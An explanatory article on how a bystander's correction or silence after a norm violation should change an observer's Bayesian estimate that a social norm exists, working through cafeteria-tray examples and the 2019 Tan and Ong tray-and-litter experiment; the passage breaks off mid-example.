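# How bystanders' reactions to a violation change the belief that a social norm exists

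## What a social norm is and who takes part when one is broken

A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and disapprove of one another for breaking. Most norms are informal, so newcomers have to work out how close to stand to a stranger, how loudly to talk or whether to leave a tip, largely by watching other people. Some of the most useful moments to watch are when someone seems to break a rule and someone else either reacts or does nothing.

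*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a traveller who walks into a cafeteria in an unfamiliar country. The room has a tray return at the far end but no sign about using it. One diner walks all the way over to return a tray. A second leaves without returning theirs, and a third person goes up to the second and loudly scolds them.

The first diner may have returned the tray because people here expect each other to, or just because this diner likes things tidy. The second diner left without returning a tray, which makes it even harder to tell whether a norm exists. The scolding is a different kind of evidence because it concerns someone else's tray, and a preference for returning one's own tray would not explain it.

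The actor is the person whose behaviour may follow or break the norm. Both of the first two diners are actors. The person who did the scolding is a bystander, a third party who sees the violation, is not its victim, and may react to it. Tan and Ong, who built an experiment on a similar tray scene, call this person the "judge". The traveller is the observer, who watches the actor and the bystander and tries to work out whether a rule exists. A computer program can also be an observer. The roles can overlap. The traveller also saw the abandoned tray and kept quiet, and so was a bystander of a sort, though one who did not know the local rules.

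If there is a victim here, it is whoever has to clear the tray away. The extra work would be an obvious explanation for a complaint from that person, even without a norm. Bystanders don't have that motive. Third parties like them do much of the everyday work of enforcing norms, according to Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, which is how a group can come to punish offences with no identifiable victim, such as offences against gods or nature.

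A sanction is any negative response to a violation. *Social sanctions in response to injunctive norm violations* (Douglas, Holley and colleagues, 2024) gives examples ranging from scolding someone for littering, to spreading gossip about them, to shutting them out of the group. A correction is a reaction that tells the actor the behaviour was unacceptable, for instance by asking the second diner to take the tray back. Silence is the absence of any visible reaction from a bystander who saw the violation and could have reacted.

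The word "visible" matters in that last definition because groups differ in how they show disapproval, and a foreigner can easily miss a reprimand that a local would recognize. Leibo and colleagues describe how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood their repeated warnings against public displays of emotion. Her hosts had to use increasingly strong sanctions before she understood.

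### What people do and what people approve of

The word "norm" has two easily confused meanings, which Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. Eating lunch at half past twelve is a descriptive norm in an office where most people do it and nobody minds when a colleague eats at two. If everybody minds when a colleague eats someone else's lunch, the office has an injunctive norm against it.

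People mostly do what others approve of, but the two can differ, as Cialdini and colleagues showed in a hospital parking garage. They watched 139 visitors return to their cars and find a large handbill tucked under the windshield wiper, with no bin nearby. The researchers had strewn the garage floor with wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups for some visitors and cleaned it for others. In the dirty garage, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. When a stranger working for the researchers had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, the gap grew to 54% against 6%, though that comparison rests on only 55 people.

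Americans presumably disapproved of littering equally on both floors. The floors differed in the evidence they gave of what people did there. An observer who counted the rubbish on the dirty floor could have predicted fairly well how the next visitor would behave, but would have learned almost nothing about whether people approved of littering.

Bystanders matter mainly for injunctive norms. A patient observer can learn a descriptive norm by counting how often people do something, which is why Tan and Ong set descriptive norms aside. Counting doesn't reveal approval or disapproval, so somebody has to express them or the observer has to infer them from something else. A "social norm", in the sense of a rule whose breach people disapprove of, is an injunctive norm.

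Researchers use different terms for the same kinds of norms. *Norm Dynamics*, a review of research in several disciplines by Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2024), lists "empirical expectations" and "folkways" as other names for descriptive norms, and "normative expectations", "mores" and "taboos" among the names for injunctive norms.

An injunctive norm is either prescriptive, meaning it requires an act such as returning a tray, or prohibitive, meaning it forbids an act such as dropping litter in the street. Some researchers call prescriptive norms "obligations" or "obligative norms". Many write "proscriptive" instead of "prohibitive", though "proscriptive" is easy to misread as "prescriptive".

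*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) combines several earlier definitions into a working definition that covers both types of norm. It defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a particular community and a particular kind of situation. The instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of the community demand it of each other and enough of them follow it.

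Each part of this definition excludes something. Returning your tray might be a norm in the cafeteria but not in the restaurant with waiters across the street. A diner who returns trays out of private conviction, in a place where nobody else cares, is following a personal rule rather than a social norm. A habit that everyone shares but nobody demands, like brushing one's teeth in the morning, is not a social norm either. The definition leaves "enough" undefined, and probably has to. One diner who walks away from a tray does not show that there is no norm.

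Theorists disagree about whether people must "demand" something of each other out loud, or if it is enough that they hold it against anyone who fails to do it.

### Whether a norm needs sanctions

An older tradition in social science treats punishment as part of what a norm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) traces this view to the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the sociologist James Coleman. For Axelrod, a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they don't. Coleman identified the norm with the sanctions that steer the behaviour.

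In psychology, Douglas and colleagues hold a current version of this view. They call sanctions the "defining characteristic" of injunctive norms and say that no injunctive norm exists where a breach brings no punishment. They also give a slightly different definition, in which a norm exists when group members believe that others should behave in a certain way and *expect* those who don't to be punished. The two definitions differ because people can go on expecting punishment for some time after it has stopped.

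Kelly and Davis (2018), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, take the same view for a different reason. They want to explain behaviour by its causes, and argue that if reward and punishment play no part in explaining why people do something, then within that kind of explanation there is no sense in which anyone ought to do it. But their account also relies heavily on psychology. A person who has absorbed a norm feels an urge to follow it and an urge to punish those who break it, and a stronger motive can override either urge. So on their account, a bystander can hold the norm and want to speak up but still stay silent.

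Leibo and colleagues give another definition that includes sanctions, in a theory meant to cover AI systems as well as people. They call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Conventional" means that people repeat the pattern because others did so before them, much as people say "hello" when they pick up the phone. The pattern must also extend across a large group of strangers, so a family's rule that its members wash their hands on coming home is not a norm.

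In this theory, a sanction does not have to reach the offender. People who complain to their friends about something the president did are sanctioning the president, even though the president will never hear of it. The main effect is on what the friends think a president may do. In the same way, the traveller learned something from the scolding in the cafeteria despite having done nothing wrong.

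In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people expect of each other. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and would prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow the rule, and that enough others expect them to follow it. For some people that expectation is enough, while others must also believe that those who expect them to follow the rule may sanction them. Bicchieri says explicitly that social norms may go entirely unenforced. Kelly and Davis, who argue against her on other points, agree that her definition does not strictly imply sanctions, although in practice the expectations often lead to them.

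Her definition also allows a norm to exist when people are not following it, which Malle and colleagues' definition does not. Her example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. He reported that they mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay, and hunted alone so as not to have to share. They would not have needed to do this if no norms required them to repay help and share food.

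Suppose every regular at the cafeteria thinks that people should return their trays, and knows that the others think so too. But they are all so polite that nobody has ever commented on an abandoned tray, frowned at one, or grumbled about it afterwards. Is there a norm of returning trays?

Returning trays is a norm under Bicchieri's definition if the regulars prefer to do it because of what they expect of one another. It is not a norm under Leibo and colleagues' definition because there is no pattern of sanctioning, although grumbling at home over dinner could have supplied one. It also isn't a norm under Douglas and colleagues' stricter wording. It could remain one under their looser wording if the regulars still expected a scolding for not returning a tray, but that expectation seems unlikely to last if nobody is ever scolded.

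Silence therefore has a different role in each account. If a norm consists of sanctions, a bystander who says nothing withholds a small part of it. One silence hardly matters, since the pattern belongs to a whole population, but if everyone always stays silent, there is no norm left to detect. If a norm consists of expectations, silence is only a possible sign that the bystander does not care about trays. A bystander who cares a good deal may equally stay silent because they are shy or in a hurry.

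The encyclopedia entry raises two objections to the sanction view: anthropologists have described norms that involve no sanctions, and people often follow norms when they are anonymous and nobody could punish them. Anonymous compliance is evidence against the idea that people comply only out of fear, but it does not show that a norm could exist in a group that never sanctioned anybody. The anthropological cases, if they are accurate, are more damaging to the sanction view because they are roughly real-life versions of the polite cafeteria.

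Bicchieri's account has a gap too, because it doesn't explain where the expectations come from. People have to learn what others expect of them, and one obvious way is to watch someone get scolded. Expectations can also weaken. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a community with strict norms of honesty that a large band of thieves moves into. People stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm probably disappears. Years of silence when people break a norm about trays could have the same effect. So even on the view that treats silence as a symptom, silence can help end a norm over a long enough period, though not over the single lunch that the traveller sees.

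The expectation account seems to fit that situation better, because people can disapprove of a violation without saying so. In countries where people are too polite to object, a traveller who took silence to mean that nobody disapproved would often be mistaken.

### In force, believed in, and good

A norm is in force if the group now holds it, whether or not it is a good norm. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) notes that the norms that prevail in a community can be more or less fair, and that people can criticise and change them. Some are harmful. Philosophers have used the theory of norms to explain how duelling and honour killing became stable practices, and in laboratory experiments punishment by peers has kept wasteful norms going. A bystander who sneered at a man for refusing a duel gave onlookers sound evidence that a norm was in force,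 but no evidence that duelling was a good idea.

People can also be wrong about whether a norm is in force. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this kind of mistake about what others think pluralistic ignorance, and it often happens because everyone hides the same opinion. A newcomer who asked these landlords about local attitudes would have picked up the same mistaken belief.

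Cases like this are awkward because beliefs about a norm also help sustain it. Bicchieri would still call a rule a social norm if people followed it only because each wrongly thought the others insisted on it, and she thinks such mistakes may explain how norms that most people dislike survive. The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors would not call such a rule a social norm, because they require that a significant proportion of the group actually have the relevant attitudes and that a significant proportion know this.

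The traveller's norm estimate is the probability the traveller assigns to the norm being in force. This estimate could be too high if the scolding comes from a local whom everyone else ignores, or too low if the regulars all care about trays but nobody felt like saying so that day. In either case, the traveller's opinion doesn't change what the regulars expect of one another.

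## How a correction or a silence changes the estimate, step by step

When a diner abandons a tray and a bystander then objects or says nothing, the traveller has two new pieces of evidence to combine with their existing belief. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives how much each piece should change the traveller's estimate of how likely it is that a norm exists.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a norm are the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by the odds plus one: 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

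odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the norm exists, divided by its probability if the norm does not exist. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. A scolding can be strong evidence of a norm even if scoldings are rare when the norm exists, as long as they are far rarer when it does not.

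### One tray in two kinds of cafeteria

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the traveller walks in thinking there is a 0.6 probability that a tray-return norm exists. Suppose also that a diner leaves the tray behind with probability 0.4 if there is a norm and 0.8 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio for an abandoned tray is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, so seeing one lowers the odds of a norm from 1.5 to 0.75 and the traveller's estimate from 0.6 to 0.43.

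Suppose the bystander, who has seen all this, corrects the diner with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.1 if it does not. A correction then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds from 0.75 to 3.75 and the estimate to 0.79. Silence has probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.9 if it does not, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.56, which lowers the odds from 0.75 to 0.42 and the estimate to 0.29.

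After the correction, the traveller is more confident that the rule exists than when they walked in, even though they have just watched someone break it. If the diner had returned the tray instead, the ratio would have been 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, and the estimate would have risen to 0.82. With these numbers, seeing someone told off for breaking a rule is almost as strong evidence for the rule as seeing someone follow it.

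In another country, people hardly ever correct strangers. A bystander there speaks up with probability 0.1 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't. Everything else stays the same.

| | People often correct | People rarely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correction if the norm exists | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a correction if it does not | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Estimate before the reaction | 0.43 | 0.43 |
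| Estimate after a correction | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Estimate after silence | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Silence barely moves the estimate in the second country because nine in ten bystanders would have said nothing even if the norm existed. Silence counts against a norm only to the extent that people would be expected to correct violations if the norm existed. If nobody ever corrected anyone, the ratio for silence would be 1 and the traveller would learn nothing from it. If bystanders corrected 95% of violations where a norm existed and 10% where none did, a single silence would lower the estimate from 0.43 to 0.04.

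The strength of a correction as evidence of a norm depends mostly on how often people make corrections when there is no norm. A correction is stronger evidence in the second country because people there make one only one time in a hundred when there is no norm. Being more reticent in general would not have this effect. If people in the second country made corrections a fifth as often as people in the first, with or without a norm, the probability of a correction would be 0.1 with a norm and 0.02 without one, and the ratio would still be 5.

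If we count only the reactions and assume that each comes from a separate occasion, one correction outweighs two silences but not three in the first country. In the second country, it outweighs 24 silences.

Developmental psychologists face the same problem when they study whether children understand norms. In their review of this research, *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) treat a child's spontaneous protest at a violation as very good evidence that the child understands the norm. They call the absence of protest inconclusive, since the child may be shy or may not care. Adults have their own reasons for staying silent, which a later section covers.

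### Why the possible changes balance

Before the bystander reacts, the traveller can work out how likely each reaction is. In the first country, the probability of a correction is 0.429 × 0.5 plus 0.571 × 0.1, or 0.271, and the probability of silence is 0.729. The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.271 × 0.789 + 0.729 × 0.294, or 0.43, which is the traveller's current estimate. In the second country, the probability of a correction is only about 0.05, and the weighted average is again 0.43.

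This holds for any set of numbers. If the traveller could expect the bystander's reaction to raise the estimate on average, they would have good reason to raise it now.

If an observer would treat a correction as evidence for a norm, consistency requires treating silence as evidence against it. The drop in the estimate after silence may be tiny, as in the second country, but there must be some drop to balance the possible rise after a correction.

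### When the bystander just wants a clean table

Even if there is no norm, a bystander might correct someone one time in ten because some people like clean tables. They might ask a stranger to take a tray back without supposing that anyone else in the room would agree.

Tan and Ong separate the two explanations by treating a norm as a constraint that everyone in the same setting shares and a desire as belonging to one person. Their causal models, which the next section describes, therefore include the shared norm and a separate desire for each person.

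An observer who ignores the bystander's own desires will read too much into a correction. Suppose the traveller sees the bystander carrying a full tray and looking for a seat, and the only free table has the dirty tray on it. This bystander is close to being a victim and would probably say something anyway. If the probability of a correction is 0.6 with a norm and 0.4 without (again invented), the ratio is only 1.5, and the estimate rises from 0.43 to 0.53 instead of to 0.79. A bystander who is already leaving has much less to gain. If that person speaks up with probability 0.4 where there is a norm and 0.02 where there isn't, the estimate rises from 0.43 to 0.94.

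The same reasoning applies to the actor. Tan and Ong point out that when people see someone picking up rubbish from a pavement, they tend to assume the person is acting from a sense of obligation, because hardly anybody enjoys doing it. An unpleasant act is better evidence of a prescriptive norm than a pleasant one, since fewer people would do it for its own sake.

People who grow up with a norm, though, often come to want what it requires, so a bystander's evident dislike of dirty tables may be a product of the norm. The traveller should treat a correction that comes from a personal wish as weaker evidence of a norm, but perhaps not dismiss it entirely.

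### Why it helps if the people are strangers to each other

A second correction from the same bystander adds little evidence that a norm exists, because one person's fussiness can explain both. Corrections from several unconnected people are much harder to explain that way.

Suppose that on three different days, three people who don't know each other each ask a different diner to take a tray back. With the probabilities from the first country, and counting only the corrections, each correction multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 5. Together they multiply the odds by 125, which raises the estimate from 0.43 to 0.99. Without a norm, one person in ten would complain anyway, so the chance that all three would complain is one in a thousand, compared with one in eight if there is a norm.

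The traveller can multiply the ratios like this only if the three people's reasons for complaining, apart from the norm itself, are independent of each other. If they are siblings raised by the same fastidious father, their upbringing explains all three corrections, and the estimate should stay only slightly above 0.79.

Agreement between strangers can have a common cause other than a norm. Everyone on a street may open an umbrella because it has started to rain. Corrections are less likely than plain behaviour to mislead in this way, because people with umbrellas don't usually tell off those without. If every regular in the cafeteria happened to dislike dirty tables and told off anyone who left one, the regulars would come close to having a norm under definitions based on sanctions.

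Children make a similar distinction between the shared and the personal very early. Schmidt and Rakoczy's review describes experiments in which infants about one year old expected different people to use the same word for an object, or to use a tool in the same way, but did not expect them to share tastes. The reviewers add that these expectations may concern only what people will do, not what they ought to do.

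### Where the starting estimate comes from

The 0.6 in the example could come partly from the room, since a tray return suggests that somebody wants people to use it, and partly from cafeterias the traveller has known at home. People may also be generally inclined to see norms, even where nobody has reacted to anything.

The best-known evidence for such a readiness comes from Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), who call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, they found that children of this age inferred norms from what an adult did even when the adult had given no sign, in words or behaviour, that any norm applied. The children then enforced these norms on third parties who "broke" them.

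Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) describe an earlier test of this kind in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. They tested 64 three-year-olds at daycare centres in Germany. Each child watched an adult do something with unfamiliar objects. In one task, the adult used a suction head to push a small block across a foam board until it fell into a gutter. The child had a turn, and then a puppet got the block into the gutter by tilting the board instead. The researchers wanted to see whether the child would object.

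The adult never said that there was a right way to do it. For half of the children, the adult handled the objects as if they were familiar, and for the other half, the adult seemed puzzled by them and made up the action on the spot. The researchers also varied whether the adult addressed the child by name and made eye contact or was a stranger working alone at another table.

Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the action, and in 1.13 when the adult seemed to be inventing it. Whether the adult had addressed them made no difference. Even among children who had copied the adult exactly, protest was more common if the adult had looked familiar with the objects (70% of tasks against 42%), so the children were not merely defending what they had just done themselves.

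These results fit a likelihood-ratio account quite well. An adult is more likely to make confident, practised movements if there is an established way of using the objects, and more likely to fumble if there isn't. But the children who watched an adult fumble still objected in more than a quarter of the tasks, and 17 of those 32 children objected at least once. Either they started with a high estimate that a norm existed, or they needed very little evidence to infer one.

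The children may also have been objecting for some other reason. The protest score included plain commands such as "Don't put it there!" as well as remarks about how the game goes. Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that much normative behaviour rests on general-purpose mental processes that humans share with many other species. If that is right, a child might object simply because the puppet did something unexpected. Surprise is a less natural explanation for the effect of the adult's manner, since Max's action was equally new to both groups. However, a confident demonstration could have made the children expect a repeat more strongly.

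A recent study suggests that protest is an even weaker guide to what children believe about a group. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, had 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds make up their own way to play with a toy. A new puppet then played with it the "wrong" way. The five-year-olds protested about as often when they had invented and played the game alone as when they had done both with others. The three-year-olds also protested, though less often. A child who has just invented a rule alone has no evidence that anyone else holds it, so a three-year-old's protest is probably weak evidence of a society's norms.

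### Adults, children and an unbiased learner

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people directly and comparing their answers with what Bayes' rule gives. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, did this with 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. They asked how many people a rule covers, and told participants from the start that there were rules.

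Participants saw an imaginary island with about a hundred inhabitants. In all but one version of the task, the inhabitants were a mix of two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, in varying proportions. About a third of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the comment "This is against the rule." Participants then said whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

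Suppose all four offenders were Glerks, and Glerks make up 20% of the island. If the rule covered everyone and the video picked offenders at random, the chance that all four would be Glerks is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 625. If the rule covered only Glerks, all four offenders would be certain to be Glerks. A learner who began with even odds should give a rule for everyone a probability of less than 0.2%. If Glerks made up 80% of the island, a rule for everyone would produce four Glerks about 41% of the time, and the learner should give it a probability of 29%.

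Adults responded to the size of the group, but they applied the rule to the other group far more often than the model did. They applied it 28% of the time when the offenders came from the 20% minority and 48% of the time when the offenders came from the 80% majority. Children applied it 52% and 55% of the time, respectively. Most of the difference between children and adults came from the five- and six-year-olds, who applied it 66% of the time even in the minority condition.

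Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a starting estimate that favours rules covering everyone, though they leave its exact nature open. A high starting estimate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two conditions require different ones. A learner who otherwise followed the model would have to begin 99.6% sure that the rule covered everyone to end up at 28% in the minority condition, but only 69% sure to end up at 48% in the majority condition. The adults apparently also gave the evidence less weight than it has in the model, perhaps because they didn't see the four offenders as a random sample.

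The traveller would face the same question if everyone scolded in the cafeteria wore a student badge. People in that position would probably conclude too quickly that visitors must return their trays too.

### From what is common to what people approve of

People infer what others approve of from how often they do it, though frequency is a poor guide to approval. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues measured how much people rely on it in six online studies with 2,671 participants, reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (2024). In five of the studies, participants read short scenarios about behaviour such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or wearing socks with sandals, and rated from 0 to 100 how far most people would approve. Later they read the scenarios again, this time learning that either 80% or 20% of the people in them behaved that way, and gave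 new ratings.

Learning that a behaviour was common raised the approval ratings by 0.81 standard deviations, a large effect, while learning that it was uncommon lowered them by only 0.16. Participants' own views of whether the behaviour was moral hardly changed in either case, so they were changing their minds about what other people approve of.

The pooled figures cover only behaviours that people tend to frown on, because the ratings for admirable ones were already near the top of the scale. For these behaviours, a rise in the approval rating means less confidence in a norm against them. The participants were in roughly the traveller's position after the diner abandons the tray, except that they heard about a group of people instead of one person.

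The lopsided result may reflect what people already believed rather than a bias. Someone who already thinks few people cheat on tests learns much more from hearing that 80% did than from hearing that only 20% did. Deutchman and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this: the more common participants had thought a behaviour was, the less they shifted when they learned it was common and the more they shifted when they learned it was rare.

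### What a readiness to see norms does to later evidence

Suppose a second traveller shares the three-year-olds' outlook and walks into the first cafeteria 95% sure that a tray-return norm exists. Seeing the abandoned tray lowers this estimate to 0.90. A correction would then raise it to 0.98, while silence would lower it to 0.84. These reactions multiply the odds by the same factors as before, but they change the estimate much less than they did for the traveller who began at 0.6. For that traveller, a correction added 36 percentage points and silence subtracted 13.

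Repeated evidence can still lower a high starting estimate. If the second traveller sees three different diners abandon their trays on three separate occasions, and a different bystander say nothing each time, the estimate drops to 0.29, the level the first traveller's estimate reached after one silence.

How someone learned a norm may affect how much contrary evidence they need to abandon it. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) found in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* that signs that an adult is teaching affect how strong a norm children infer. A child who infers a stronger norm should need to see more people ignore it without objection before giving it up.

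The problem is worse if the readiness to see norms also changes how the observer interprets each reaction. An observer who feels sure of the norm may decide that the bystander was shy, or hadn't noticed the tray, and so raise the probability of silence under the norm from 0.5 to 0.9. Silence is then equally likely with or without a norm, and no number of silences will lower the estimate. If bystanders in that cafeteria really are shy, the observer is right to make the change. But an observer who makes it only because they already believe in the norm is counting that belief twice.

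Bystanders' reactions cannot change the belief of someone who already gives the norm a probability of 1, because infinite odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio above zero are still infinite. This is a problem for experiments on familiar norms. Tan and Ong chose norms that are common but not universal, but many of their participants were certain that the norm existed before they saw anyone do anything.

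## The tray and litter experiment of 2019

Tan and Ong tested whether ordinary people change their beliefs about norms roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them two short illustrated stories. One was about a prescriptive norm, returning a tray after a meal, and the other was about a prohibitive norm, not littering.

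### Bailey's tray and Avery's paper

In the tray story, Bailey has just finished a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and can return the tray or leave it. After a first round of questions, participants learned that Bailey left the tray and that Casey saw this without Bailey knowing. Casey could ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. Participants then answered a second round of questions.

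The litter story has the same structure. Avery is walking along a city street with some crumpled paper and can hold on to it or toss it on the ground. Avery tosses it. Darcy sees this without Avery knowing and can either keep walking or ask Avery to pick it up.

Bailey and Avery are the actors, Casey and Darcy are the bystanders, and the participants are the observers. Neither actor knows that anyone is watching, which makes their behaviour easier to interpret. If Bailey had looked Casey in the eye and left the tray anyway, participants might have wondered whether Bailey knew that people there don't object. Casey's and Darcy's corrections are also mild requests, whereas the bystander in the foreign cafeteria scolded someone loudly.

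### Who answered which questions

Tan and Ong split the participants into five groups for each story and asked each group something different.

| Group | What participants judged | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How likely the norm is to exist, and how likely each character is to want the outcome, both in general and with or without the norm | 51 | 49 |
| B | How likely each action is, given what the character wants | 24 | 25 |
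| C | How likely each action is, given that the norm does or does not exist | 25 | 25 |
| D | How likely each action is, given both | 51 | 50 |
| E | How likely the norm is to exist, and what each character wants, given what the characters did | 49 | 51 |

Every participant read both stories in random order and was randomly assigned to a group separately for each story. The same person could be in group B for the tray story and group E for the litter story.

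Groups A to D supplied the inputs for Bayes' rule. The researchers put these into their models, calculated what an observer with those assumptions should conclude, and compared the result with what group E did conclude. This is a fairly demanding test because the researchers predicted group E's conclusions from other people's assumptions and did not adjust the models to fit group E's answers.

No participant gave both the inputs to Bayes' rule and the conclusions for the same story. The experiment can therefore show only whether the average answers are consistent with Bayes' rule, not whether any individual reasons that way.

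### Three theories of how a norm affects people

In the previous section's example, a bystander had a 0.5 probability of correcting someone if a norm exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. Those figures combine bystanders who want the tray returned with bystanders who don't care, whereas Tan and Ong's models separate the two groups.

Let N stand for whether the norm exists, D1 for whether Bailey wants to return the tray, and D2 for whether Casey wants it returned. In the model that the researchers call Fully Connected, the norm affects what people want, and the norm and people's wants both affect what they do. The observer's estimate after seeing both characters act is then

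P(N | Bailey leaves, Casey's reaction) ∝ P(N) × [Σ P(D1 | N) × P(Bailey leaves | D1, N)] × [Σ P(D2 | N) × P(Casey's reaction | D2, N)]

Each Σ adds the case in which the character has the desire to the case in which they don't. ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probability that the norm exists, the observer calculates the right-hand side once assuming the norm exists and once assuming it doesn't, then divides the first result by the sum of both.

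The right-hand bracket can reproduce the earlier figures. Suppose 80% of bystanders want the tray returned where the norm exists. 60% of those bystanders ask for it to be returned, and 10% of the others also ask because they feel they should. The probability of a correction is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5. Where there is no norm, suppose 50% of bystanders want the tray returned, 20% of those ask, and nobody else does. The probability is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 5 as before. Corrections are more likely under the norm because more people want the tray returned and because people are more likely to ask, whether or not they want it returned.

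Each of the two rival models removes one of these effects.

In the Joint Effect model, a norm doesn't change what people want, so P(D1) replaces P(D1 | N) in the formula and P(D2) replaces P(D2 | N). The researchers compare this separation between what people want to do and what they should do to Kant's distinction between desire and duty.

In the Desire Mediation model, a norm affects behaviour only by changing what people want. P(Bailey leaves | D1) replaces P(Bailey leaves | D1, N), and the term for Casey's reaction changes in the same way. The researchers link this to Hume's view that only desires move people to act. On this model, two people who want equally strongly to leave their trays are equally likely to do so, even if only one of them is in a cafeteria with the norm.

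All three models describe how ordinary people think norms work, and Tan and Ong say they are not offering a philosophical account of norms. Hume could be right about motivation even if most people reason as if he were wrong.

The researchers also tested two cut-down models, one with only desires and one with only norms, to see whether observers need to consider both.

### How the norm estimates changed

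In both stories, participants considered the norm less likely to exist after a violation. Their estimate rose again if the bystander corrected the actor, and was lower if the bystander said nothing. Bayes' rule requires changes in these directions whenever violations are less common, and corrections more common, where a norm exists.

The rise after a correction is the most interesting of these results because Bailey left the tray in either case, and the only new information was Casey's reaction. Participants used that reaction to infer a rule that applied to Bailey, as people would if they thought of norms as shared.

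They attributed the correction only partly to the norm, though. After Casey asked Bailey to return the tray, they also thought it more likely that Casey personally wanted it returned. The traveller ought to consider both explanations too when a bystander might simply want a clean table.

The sizes of the changes are harder to determine. Tan and Ong plot the average estimates as bars, but their text gives only the directions and reports no significance test for any change in the norm estimate. The evidence is also stronger for some of the three changes than for others.

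Group A gave the starting estimates and group E gave the estimates after a violation, so some of the fall between them could come from who happened to be in each group. The rise after a correction doesn't have this problem because group E gave the estimates both before and after the correction.

The evidence about silence is the weakest. The researchers state that the estimate was higher after the correction than just after the violation. For silence, they write only that estimates "decreased" when nobody complied or enforced the norm. The violation alone could explain a decrease from the starting estimate. Showing that silence itself lowered the estimate requires a comparison with the estimate just after the violation, and the researchers do not make that comparison separately in the text.

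The sample sizes were also better suited to detecting large effects. The researchers calculated that they had more than a 93% chance of detecting a large difference between answers within a group. A small effect would be easy to miss with about 50 people, and silence can have a much smaller effect than a correction, as it did in both invented cafeterias.

Tan and Ong also do not say whether a correction raised the estimate above its starting level, as it did for the traveller in the cafeteria. Their experiment was poorly suited to detecting such a rise, because participants who began nearly certain of the norm had almost no room to become more confident.

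### How well each model predicted the answers

The ingredients are also evidence about which model people have in mind. Participants in group A thought that both characters' desires depended on whether the norm existed. The differences were large and statistically significant in both stories, which counts against the Joint Effect model. Participants in group D thought that the norm changed what people would do even when their desires stayed the same, which counts against Desire Mediation and leaves the Fully Connected model.

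The predictions of group E's conclusions were less clear-cut. This table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average answers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Model | Tray | Litter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully Connected | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Joint Effect | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Desire Mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
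| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.423 |

The ranking of the three full models for litter is the reverse of their ranking for the tray. Desire Mediation best predicted conclusions about the tray, even though the results from group D had contradicted its main assumption. Tan and Ong call this surprising and say the tray results are hard to interpret. They still favour the Fully Connected model because of the ingredients, the litter results and its slightly higher average.

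### Why Desire Mediation went wrong on litter

In the litter story, the Desire Mediation model's norm estimate was too high after Avery dropped the paper, and again after Darcy said nothing. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens.

Suppose an observer starts with a norm estimate of 0.75. The observer thinks 40% of people in Avery's position would want to drop the paper if there is a norm against littering, and 60% if there isn't. Of the people who want to drop it, 50% do so if there is a norm and 90% if there isn't. Of those who don't particularly want to, 10% drop it anyway if there is a norm and 30% if there isn't.

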